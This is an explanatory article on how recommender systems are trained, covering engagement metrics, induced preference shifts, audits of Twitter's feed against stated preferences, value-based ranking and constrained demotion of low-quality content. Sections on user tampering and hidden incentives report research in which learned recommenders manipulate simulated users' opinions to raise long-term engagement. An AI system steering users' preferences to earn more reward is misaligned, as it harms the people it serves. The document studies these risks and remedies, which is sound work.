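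Retention doesn't always reflect satisfaction, even on subscription services. A member who has forgotten to cancel still counts as retained, and a departure counts as a loss even if the member leaves happily after finishing a favourite series.

The argument is much weaker for a free app, where coming back takes one tap and may follow from boredom, a notification or habit. If two people each open a video app 20 times a day in the same pattern, Kuaishou's measure of return time gives both the same reward, even if one enjoys a few minutes of comedy between deliveries and the other has twice deleted and reinstalled the app and wishes they could stop. The measure also counts a shorter gap between visits as an improvement for someone who already visits every day, whereas a measure of daily retention would not change.

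Some researchers assume that continued use means satisfaction. Xue and colleagues write that a user who visits more often and watches more in each session is satisfied with the recommendations. *MTRec* (2025), by researchers at Huawei and several universities, tries to infer people's private satisfaction from their behaviour. The method assumes that people act to maximise their total satisfaction, then looks for the rewards that would make their observed choices sensible. A person who keeps watching and regrets it does not fit this assumption, so the method will tend to count compulsive viewing as enjoyment. In a seven-day live test on a short-video platform, *MTRec* raised average viewing time by 7%, which could reflect either better videos or a stronger habit.

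The two sides disagree about whether people would endorse their return visits on reflection. Both expect visits to rise, so counting them cannot settle the disagreement, and neither can Meta's question about whether people are likely to return. Asking people in both groups of an experiment whether they want to use the service less would reveal more, as would letting them set a daily limit in advance and checking whether the new recommender makes them exceed it more often. The published results from Kuaishou's and Pinterest's live tests include neither measure.

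## Simulated users whose preferences the recommender can change

When a platform rewards its recommender for users' later behaviour, as Spotify and Kuaishou do, the recommender can score well either by finding items that suit users or by changing their preferences to make them easier to engage. Such a change is called an induced preference shift. Researchers cannot observe preferences directly, so much of the research uses simulated users whose preferences the researchers have programmed.

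The computer scientist Stuart Russell made widely known the concern that recommender systems change users' preferences. He argues in his book *Human Compatible* that an algorithm maximises clicks by making people's preferences more predictable. The blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021) quotes this argument, calls it a bold claim and asks what evidence supports it.

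### Fewer clicks today, more tomorrow

Suppose a news app recommends one video a day for two days. A user has a 50% chance of clicking a calm report and a 30% chance of clicking a political rant. Being shown a rant makes the user angrier and raises their chance of clicking another one the next day to 80%.

| Recommendations | Clicks on day 1 | Clicks on day 2 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reports | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
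| Two rants | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

A system that scores only the immediate response recommends the report on the first day. A policy that maximises clicks over both days recommends the rants, because it loses 0.2 clicks on the first day and gains 0.3 on the second. Discounting would prevent this only if the discount factor γ were below two-thirds, and Kuaishou's retention system uses 0.95. The same calculation could lead a music service to play an unfamiliar band that a listener will come to love, so the reward can't be used to tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones.

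*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result for a simple case in which a user can change once and never change back. If the changed user yields a higher average reward than any policy could get from the unchanged user, changing the user is optimal over a long enough horizon.

A longer horizon can also remove a bad incentive, such as showing clickbait, which gains a click now but loses users' trust later. It helps when the harm to users eventually lowers the reward, as lost trust does. It doesn't help when the harm is a lasting taste for rants, because that raises the reward.

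### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built a simulation in which a policy learned a plan like this without being programmed to. They use "user tampering" to mean a recommender manipulating people's opinions through its suggestions to increase long-term engagement. To detect it, they compare the learned policy with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. If the two policies ever make different recommendations, the learned policy is exploiting its influence. This test would also flag harmless influence, such as deliberately introducing a listener to jazz.

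At each of 30 steps, the simulated recommender offers an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source and gets a reward if the user clicks. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Following research on polarisation, Kasirzadeh and Evans assume that an article from the opposing side makes people more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. The recommender's only inputs are its past offers and the user's past clicks.

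For left-wing users, the trained policy first recommended mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it switched to right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked them. In the second half it recommended left-wing articles, which the users had become more likely to click. It treated right-wing users the same way, with left and right swapped, but gave centrists what they already preferred because its recommendations could not polarise them. The policy also used this strategy on users who had not been in the training data.

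A much cruder recommender earned similar rewards by choosing sources at random for ten steps and then sticking with the one that had done best. Tampering was therefore hardly necessary for high engagement in this setting, yet repeated training runs kept producing policies that tampered. A designer would have to notice the manipulative policy before replacing it, but might lose little engagement by doing so.

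### Why a short horizon is not a complete defence

If rewarding future clicks gives a recommender an incentive to change users' preferences, one remedy is to reward only the next click. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that the process used to tune a model can bring the incentive back. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data, for example by changing users' interests or driving some users away.

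One study examined population-based training, which trains many versions of a model at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and makes small changes to the copies' settings. Even if each version learns only from immediate rewards, this selection favours versions whose earlier actions made their later task easier.

In one test, a program repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Defecting scored half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowered the next round's score by a full point. A learner that ignores the future should always defect, and ordinary training nearly always produced this behavior. But programs trained in a large group with population-based training often learned to cooperate, although nothing in their individual training rewarded them for looking ahead.

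Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased users' interest in its topic, and users came back more often when the top article interested them. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate, but it also sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted almost entirely of one type of user. A recommender can therefore become more accurate by losing users whose behavior is hard to predict.

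One attempted remedy moved each version between separate copies of the environment so that it could not benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. The finding could matter for ordinary product development too, because a company that repeatedly keeps whichever ranking formula produces the best retention is also selecting on later results, even if each formula scores only the next click.

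### Predicting a preference shift before launch

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that platforms forecast how a new recommender would change its users' preferences and penalise unwanted changes during training.

In their simulation, a user's preference is a direction, such as 130°, and so is each item. Engagement is high when the two directions are close and negative when they are opposed. The user picks an item from a list with a probability proportional to:

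(share of the list) × e^(β × match between item and preference)

The higher β is, the more consistently the user picks the best match. In the simulation, β peaked at 1 for preferences near 80° and at 4 for preferences near 270°. All the users began near 130°, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their preferences to where they chose more consistently. Users also adjusted their preferences towards what they expected the feed to offer, while trying to keep enjoying what they already liked.

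A real platform has data on lists and choices but not on preferences. The researchers therefore trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories, each ten steps long. The network takes a history as input and estimates the user's next preferences. The formula above turns that estimate into a predicted choice, and training reduces the difference between predicted and actual choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the network simulates a choice from the recommender's first list, adds it to the history and repeats. The network did almost as well on histories excluded from training as a calculation that used the simulation's true rules.

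The next problem is deciding which changes are unwanted. Carroll and colleagues don't define bad changes and instead name two "safe" baselines. The first is the user's initial preferences. The second is what they call natural preferences, meaning those the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They then add both to the objective:

maximise E[ Σ (engagement now + ν₁ × engagement under initial preferences + ν₂ × engagement under natural preferences) ]

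The experiments give all three terms equal weight, and each term scores the same chosen items. In the news example, the original user would have clicked each rant 30% of the time. If random videos would have left that user unchanged, the two rants score 1.1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.3 and the two reports score 3.0, so the penalty switches the choice from the rants to the reports.

The main experiment used the simulation's true rules for both training and scoring:

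| Policy | Engagement | Same items, initial preferences | Same items, natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon policy got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by concentrating users' preferences in one region. The items it led users to had no value under their original preferences. The short-sighted policy shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less.

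The penalty kept users much closer to both baselines, but it cut the long-horizon policy's engagement by 30%, leaving it below the short-sighted policy's. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though it would not seem slight to a company like Kuaishou, which counts gains of a fraction of a per cent as successes.

The penalised policy also had the highest combined score, 16.05 against 6.33 without the penalty, but it was trained to maximise that score. In a harder test, policies were trained only on the neural network's imitation of users and then tried on the original simulated users. The penalised policy still scored 15.52, while the unpenalised one scored 3.36. The network had predicted 7.17 for the unpenalised policy, so it ranked the two correctly but greatly underestimated how badly the unpenalised one would do.

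The natural baseline is also less neutral than its name suggests, because random recommendations still come only from the platform's videos. In the simulation, they too moved preferences, in the opposite direction from the other policies.

### Which self's preferences should count?

The 2022 paper presents equal weights for the initial, natural and current preferences as a hedge. They are a compromise, and the 2024 paper examines whether any better answer exists.

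In the news example, the two reports are worth 1.0 whichever self judges them, because they don't change the user. The rants are worth 1.1 if each day's self judges that day's video, 0.6 if the original self judges both, and 1.6 if the changed self judges both. We can't tell from these totals which self should judge. If the rants were instead running videos, shown to someone who dislikes exercise and comes to love it, many people would side with the later self. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with their own example, in which changing the story makes the influence seem desirable although the mathematics stays the same.

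They compare eight objectives and find a defect in each.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each moment | Changing people pays if their new selves are easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation is even more attractive |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in early views or make the later person miserable |
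| Natural shifts reward | The person they would have become without the system | It gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still produce unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the system leaves the natural course of their preferences unchanged | It may allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | It still favours influence that pays at once, such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
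| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person, such as a reflective or better-informed self | Someone must choose that version, and serving it can still change the person into someone else |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, none of whom may be worse off than without the system | Where the versions disagree strongly, only doing nothing qualifies |

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning are closest to the first row, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who would hate to become a conspiracy theorist. The first conspiracy video is worth −100 to him, but it converts him, and each later one is worth +100. The recommender therefore has an incentive to convert Bob, since the total is positive from the third video onwards. Replacing clicks with survey answers, as Google did, does not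 remove this incentive, because Bob would give the videos five stars once converted.

Relying on Bob's initial preferences protects him only if the system learns them before he comes to believe in conspiracies. If it learns them later, the best policy by this standard is to keep him believing, and to steer him back if he starts to have doubts.

Serving a person's initial preferences can also mean changing him in a way he later regrets. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he became one. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps encouraging him there, and his later self loses 10 points at every step.

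When a user's preferences change, a designer could defer to what the user would want on reflection, since people sometimes regret a habit and give that regret more weight than the habit. But a recommender cannot observe what someone would think after ideal reflection, so the designer has to guess, and the guess is then treated as the user's "true" preferences. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a very cautious system or decide which kinds of influence are legitimate. They still hope for acceptable compromises, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of which wishes count.

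### Evidence from real users

Simulations can show that a training method will exploit an opportunity to change users' preferences, and they let researchers test remedies on simulated users whose preferences they know exactly. They can't show how common such opportunities are in practice. Krueger and colleagues built the shift in interests into their simulation, and the 2022 paper says its setting was chosen so that a long-horizon policy would manipulate people.

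The best field evidence that a deployed feed changes opinions comes from a 2023 study of X users. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 finished the study. Among people who had used the chronological feed before the study, switching to the algorithmic feed moved an index of opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). The switch had no significant effect on party identification, hostility between parties or wellbeing.

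Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists on the chronological feed. This helps explain why experiments that only switch an algorithm off can miss its influence.

The study does not show that X's system changed opinions in order to raise later engagement. X ranks posts by the immediate actions it predicts users will take, and a feed can influence people as a side effect of what it promotes. The opinion result also comes from the 24% of participants who had chosen the chronological feed, who may differ from other users.

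Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, tested something close to the random baseline in an experiment with 8 million users of a TikTok-like app in India. Replacing ranked posts with random ones reduced exposure to toxic posts by 27%, mainly because the people most interested in such posts used the app less. Those people engaged more with the toxic posts they did find, and survey answers suggested that users moved to other platforms. Random recommendations did not quickly weaken existing tastes, and the users could leave the app, which the simulated users could not do.

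Changes in users' behaviour can also be mistaken for changes in their preferences. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) considers a campaign that temporarily boosts one type of content. If users keep watching more of it afterwards, the campaign may have changed their tastes, or the recommender may have used their responses to detect a taste they already had.

A platform could separate the two by showing both groups in an experiment the same fixed list and comparing their choices. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests a similar measure for cases where preferences are hidden. It also proposes replacing the penalty with a budget that limits the total shift from a baseline and the shift in any one step. With a penalty, the recommender can still shift preferences a lot if engagement rises enough, and a fixed limit prevents this. Someone still has to choose the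 baseline, and according to the paper, the right one depends on a person's culture and stage of life.

### Language-model users and simulated moods

Newer simulations use language models as users. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), each simulated user has a stable profile, a second profile that changes as recommendations arrive, and a memory of past choices. In *PsyBer-Agent* (2026), Zhang, Shen and colleagues argue that most such users respond realistically in the short term but lack fatigue, moods and shifting preferences. Their simulator adds three changing internal states, calibrated against real activity logs. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) instead uses a mathematical model of people who respond strategically to the recommender's influence.

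These simulated users are more lifelike than ones whose preferences are represented as a direction on a circle. But many different inner states could produce the same clicks, so a match with real clicks does not establish that the simulated moods are right.

The difficulty becomes serious when a simulated mood enters the reward. Jain, Pitsko and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation*, simulated 1,000 users for 30 days. Their system normally recommends the most engaging video. After three or more days of negative or neutral mood, it switches to a policy with this reward:

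reward = engagement + α × emotional recovery + β × improvement in behaviours linked to mood

The recovery term adds a fixed bonus when a simulated user's mood changes from negative to neutral or positive. Users averaged 2.14 days in a negative mood, compared with 5.22 under a system that maximised engagement alone, and engagement was 2.25% lower.

The emotional term helped much less in a separate comparison. Removing it raised negative days only from 14.98 to 15.45, and recovery became slightly faster, taking 7.74 days instead of 7.82. The paper does not explain why there are so many more negative days here than in the main result.

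The moods are labels for patterns of engagement. Steady viewing with many interactions counts as "happy", and a lot of scrolling with little watching counts as "stressed". The model predicts these labels with 98.3% accuracy, but the researchers derived them from the same kind of activity data, and nobody reported how they felt. Someone who watches one video after another because they are too miserable to do anything else would count as happy, and the system would go back to maximising their engagement.

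## Ranking Twitter posts by what users say they want

A recommender can misread people even if their preferences never change. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the problem to a party where a guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. A platform that sees only what people consume has the same difficulty as the host.

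### An impulsive self and a deliberate self

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user looks at one item after another, and two selves decide whether to go on. The impulsive self reacts first. If the latest item appeals to it, the user moves straight to the next one. Otherwise the deliberate self decides by comparing the likely value of the coming items with that of doing something else. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app at all.

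Four numbers describe the feed and the user:

- v is the average value of an item to the deliberate self while it is still interested.
- W is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the deliberate self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self.

While the deliberate self wants to be there, the user sees 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs W. Adding the two parts gives:

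items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose W is 1 and a video app tries three changes to its feed, with these invented values:

| Feed | v | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More videos worth watching | 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Videos that are harder to stop watching | 3 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
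| Padded videos | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

All three changes double session length, but one doubles the benefit to the user and the other two halve it. The padded feed is like a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. The company can't use session length to tell the three changes apart, even if its only aim is to make users happy.

If p rises further, to 10/11, the user watches 15 items and gains nothing overall. Beyond that point the deliberate self stops opening the app. The company would see engagement climb until the user abruptly quit.

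In the model, return visits therefore show only that the user expects some benefit, not whether that benefit is 5 or 20. Even this assumes that people open the app deliberately rather than from habit.

To help separate the cases, a platform could ask people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the feed probably contains valuable items that are also hard to stop watching. The platform could also ask how long people had wanted to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising unwanted time, because an item can appeal to both selves, and someone who never opens the app has no unwanted time.

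The model assumes that only the deliberate self's preferences are the person's real ones. The case for ranking posts by what people say they want relies on a similar assumption.

### The audit of Twitter

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) checked whether Twitter's engagement ranking selected posts that people said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American adults through a website for paid studies. All used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Some took part more than once, so the team collected 1,730 completed surveys.

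A browser extension collected the first ten posts from each person's ranked feed, covering the page so the person could not read them yet. The team also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the posts in random order. They judged how the author felt, how the post made them feel, and whether it was political. For political posts, they also reported whether the author was attacking the other side and whether the post changed their view of either side. Finally, they said for each post whether they wanted to be shown others like it, answering yes, no or indifferent.

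The ranked posts expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political posts. Attacks on the author's political opponents were also more common, by 0.24 standard deviations. The ranked posts made readers feel worse about the side they opposed, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side.

The team expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings retain users, and pleasant feelings should bring people back. Readers did report more happiness, but they also reported more anger, sadness and anxiety. The ranking apparently selected posts that provoked stronger reactions of every kind.

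People wanted the ranked posts only slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they wanted the ranked political posts 0.18 standard deviations less than the chronological political posts. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the ranked feed, so time spent was a poor guide to which political posts people would say they wanted.

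Each participant rated both sets of posts, so differences between people can't explain these results. But the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The audit also recorded reactions to single posts, and those reactions may not last. The algorithm had influenced the chronological feed too, since Twitter's past recommendations had helped determine whom people followed.

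### A third feed, built from readers' answers

The team then used the answers to build another feed for each participant from the same posts, about 20 per person. A post scored 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no". The ten highest-scoring posts formed the new feed, with ties broken at random. In a variant, posts without attacks on political opponents won the ties. The supplement to an earlier version of the paper, by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), gives the averages:

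| Measure | Chronological | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference, ties broken against attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts attacking the author's political opponents | 8.5% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Anger expressed by authors (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Anger felt by readers (0 to 4) | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Happiness felt by readers (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
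| Wanted posts like this (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Compared with the engagement feed, the stated-preference feed contained a fifth fewer attacks, less anger and more posts that made readers happy. It still contained slightly more anger than the chronological feed. The rise in the last row isn't evidence of success, because the researchers used those same answers to choose the posts. They also used real answers, whereas a platform would have to predict nearly all of them, as Google does. Participants never browsed the new feed, so the audit didn't measure whether they would have used it more, or felt better for it, over weeks or months.

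Ranking by stated preferences reduced attacks almost entirely by removing posts that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as in the engagement feed. The stated-preference feed was also less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other side. For example, if a left-wing reader's engagement feed had three left-wing posts and two right-wing ones, removing one right-wing post would raise the left-wing share from 60% to 75%. Readers' feelings about the other side did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

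Engagement ranking can also favour a reader's own side. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, found that Twitter showed far-left participants about 22% more of the posts by far-left accounts they followed. The study had only 51 such participants, so the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 43%.

People may favour their own political side deliberately. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study of Facebook that grouped people by race or religion. In that study, engagement ranking increased people's exposure to their own group, and ranking by stated preferences reduced it. If people favour their own race only on impulse but their own party on reflection too, ranking by what they say they want will correct only the racial bias.

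With the variant, attacks fell below the level in the chronological feed, people wanted the posts just as much, and exposure to the reader's own side did not rise. Users had only three possible answers, so many posts tied, and the variant could rank tied posts with attacks lower without lowering stated preferences. This tie-breaking rule is a small editorial constraint, since the researchers had decided that attacks should count against a post.

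### Feeds ordered by reported values

Asking users about every post is impractical, so a platform could ask them about their values once and use the answers to rank all posts. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. GPT-4o scores how strongly a post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. Each user gives every value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system ranks posts by the weighted sum of these scores, much as X does with predicted actions.

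A post that strongly expresses caring and nothing else scores 6 for a user who gives caring a weight of 1, and −6 for a user who gives it a weight of −1. On 4,562 posts that people had also rated, the model's scores differed from the human consensus by an average of 0.95 points. Individual human raters differed from the consensus of the other raters by 1.07 points.

A post that contradicts a value scores 0 for that value, the same as an irrelevant post. Someone who asks for more tolerance therefore sees more posts that support it, but posts that mock tolerance rank no lower than irrelevant ones unless their scores on other values differ.

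The team ran two experiments to test whether people could recognise the re-ranked feeds. In the first, 141 people answered a questionnaire about their values. The researchers took about 270 posts from each person's X feed, ranked them by one of that person's most important values, and showed the top 20 beside the top 20 in X's order. Participants correctly picked the feed with more of that value 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 89.7% of the time when the value was caring, but did no better than chance when it was avoiding upsetting others (47.1%).

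In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They later recognised their feed 72.6% of the time if they had moved one slider and 61.5% if they had moved more. Both figures include lucky guesses. If people guessed at random when they saw no difference, those who had moved more than one slider truly recognised their feed in only about 23% of trials.

The order of posts in the new feeds had almost no correlation with X's order (0.06, where 1 means an identical order). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that current rankings do not reflect the values users want to see. The correlation alone can't establish that, because shuffling the posts at random would also give a correlation near zero.

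*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It compared the values of 715 American users with the posts that X promoted to them in autumn 2024. Users tended to follow accounts that expressed values they held (average correlation 0.30). But among posts from those accounts, X was more likely to promote the ones that expressed values the user cared about less (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

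Replies may be the reason. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less well, and Democrats were slightly more likely to reply to posts that conflicted with their values. People may reply to argue, and Twitter's ranking gave replies far more weight than likes, so a user who argued with one post could be shown more posts to argue with. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation causally, and their record of individual behaviour contains only 961 actions by 149 people. Arguing with a post also doesn't prove that someone would rather not have seen it, since a person who cares about equality may think it important to challenge posts that reject it.

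Both experiments asked people which feed expressed a value, but neither measured their wellbeing. People can recognise a value-ranked feed without benefiting from it. For example, someone who values caring might be better off calling a lonely friend than reading 20 posts about kindness.

### Are stated preferences the truer ones?

People have a reason to give answers that flatter themselves, and saying you want accurate news is easier than reading a long report instead of gossip. Economists call the gap between hypothetical and real choices hypothetical bias. According to *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025), economists long considered this bias enough to disqualify stated preferences, but they now use such preferences more often.

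Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 young Americans who said they wanted high-quality news but had often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. Each participant arranged a feed for an invented person, and these feeds contained better sources than one built to maximise engagement. This design removes some of the pressure to look good, but people may also choose worthier reading for others than they would want for themselves. The study can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers left out four people whose answers matched their behaviour.

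The Twitter audit provides some evidence that its participants weren't just giving polite answers. The feed built from those answers kept about as many attacks on the other political side as the engagement feed did, and people trying to appear fair-minded would presumably have rejected those posts.

Psychologists have also found that people are bad at predicting what they will enjoy. In one experiment, people predicted their reaction to an event better when they knew how a stranger had reacted to it than when they had information about the event itself. If that were generally true, a recommender that learns from similar users should predict people's enjoyment better than they can themselves.

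Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, tested this with data from MovieLens, a film-rating website that had asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. In 551 cases, the member rated the film at least a day after guessing. The guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with these ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders that the researchers trained. Adding the guess to all the information available to the recommenders reduced the squared prediction error by 26%.

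People had a smaller advantage at ranking items, which is the task a recommender actually performs. When a member later rated two films differently, the member's guesses had ranked them correctly 72% of the time, compared with 64% to 67% for the trained recommenders, and the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison also used only 551 of the 26,020 guesses, and most of the rest were for films the member never went on to rate. Members had ignored 98.8% of the three million requests for a guess. The later ratings are also self-reports, so the result shows that people can predict their own opinion of a film, but it doesn't show that the film did them any good.

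General statements about what users want are probably less reliable than answers about a particular item. In the slider experiment, the average correlation between people's values and the weights they chose for their feeds was only 0.39. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found a similar gap in how people judge AI systems' answers. Their general priorities matched the overall qualities they saw in the answers but had almost no relation to measurable features of the text. This is a problem for ranking by values, which has to use a word like "caring" to choose between two posts.

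The case for using stated preferences requires only that they correct some of the errors in engagement data, even if they are biased themselves. Milli and colleagues want platforms to give stated preferences more weight while still using engagement. The surveys that Kleinberg and colleagues propose depend even less on honest answers. If everyone exaggerates their satisfaction by the same amount after every session, a platform can still see whether satisfaction falls as sessions get longer.

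The hardest objection to answer is that people want different things at different times. Someone may want serious news at breakfast and jokes at midnight, and Chen and colleagues point out that the same person will even rate the same film differently on different occasions. A single answer about what you want "when you use Twitter" has to cover all of these occasions. Sliders that let users change the ranking weights at any time would help, but a tired user who moves them at midnight may be making the kind of impulsive choice the survey was meant to correct, or may have sensibly decided to watch something silly after a hard day. A platform could ask users to rate the same evening's feed at midnight and again the next morning, and would then have to choose between the two ratings only when they disagreed.

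## Demoting low-quality content and limiting exposure on YouTube, Facebook and Kuaishou

The tie-breaking rule in the Twitter audit penalized a post for containing an attack only when a reader wanted that post and another equally. Large platforms go further and limit the exposure of some items that people would click, watch to the end and even say they wanted. To do this for millions of items, a platform needs quality scores, which are the same for every viewer.

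Quality scores can come from paid raters, a classifier trained on raters' labels, or fixed rules. Cunningham and colleagues list several scores that companies have made public. YouTube predicts whether a video is sensationalist or authoritative, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. Facebook has used fact-checkers' labels, professional raters' scores and a measure called click gap, which is based on how much traffic a website gets from elsewhere on the web.

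Lower-quality posts often get more engagement. In 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. An internal Facebook analysis in 2019 found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality under the company's scoring system.

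The strength of the relationship between engagement and quality is hard to measure from the posts people see. If a feed shows a post only when its predicted engagement plus its quality score passes a threshold, a poor post has to be very engaging to get in. Poor posts in the feed would then look more engaging than good ones even if engagement and quality were unrelated across the catalogue. Switching to a chronological feed doesn't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement either, because it also removes the quality scores. In the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds, the share of views that went to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

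### Remove, penalise or limit

The simplest constraint removes items before ranking. Instagram makes some sensationalist or misleading posts ineligible for recommendation however much engagement they attract, according to *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, 2023), several of whose authors worked on Instagram's policies. Removal is predictable but abrupt, since a post that barely crosses the threshold loses all its recommendations.

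A platform can instead keep the item and lower its score:

final score = predicted engagement − λ × probability that the item is low quality

The platform chooses λ, the size of the penalty. It can also change the ranking weights for a whole subject. In 2021 Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher for the comments and shares it predicted they would get.

With a fixed penalty, the amount of low-quality content that people see still depends on how engaging that content is. A platform that wants to control the amount can write the limit into the problem:

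maximise E[ Σ γᵗrₜ ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗcₜ ] ≤ C

This is a constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost to the states, actions, transitions and rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning. Here rₜ is the reward at step t, cₜ is the cost (1 if the recommended item is low quality and 0 otherwise), γ is the discount factor, and C is the most exposure to low-quality items the platform will allow.

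A common way to solve it is to subtract the cost from the reward at a price, λ, and train the policy on rₜ − λcₜ. After each round of training, the system compares exposure with the limit and adjusts the price:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (exposure − C))

The number η sets how fast the penalty changes. While exposure to low-quality items is above the limit, the penalty rises and the system becomes less likely to recommend them. While exposure is below the limit, the penalty falls, and it can reach zero if exposure would stay below the limit without it.

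### The price at which a video loses its place

In a hypothetical example, a session has four slots where the most engaging candidate is a sensational video. The best ordinary video would keep the viewer watching for 4 minutes in any of them. The platform allows two sensational videos per session, and for simplicity there is no discounting.

| Sensational video | Expected minutes | Lead over the ordinary video | Score at a price of 2.4 |
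|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 6.6 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 4.6 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 3.6 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 2.6 |

At a price of zero, all four sensational videos appear, two more than the limit. With η at 0.6, the price rises to 1.2, D's score drops to 3.8, and an ordinary video replaces it. Three sensational videos remain, so the price rises to 1.8. C still scores 4.2 and keeps its place. When the price reaches 2.4, C's score falls to 3.6 and it drops out, because the price exceeds its 2-minute lead over the replacement. Exposure now matches the limit, so the price stops changing. Viewing in these four places has fallen from 27 minutes to 24.

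Now suppose creators learn to make sensational videos that hold viewers 3 minutes longer. With a fixed penalty of 2.4, all four would be recommended again. An adjustable penalty would rise above 5, until only A and B were still recommended.

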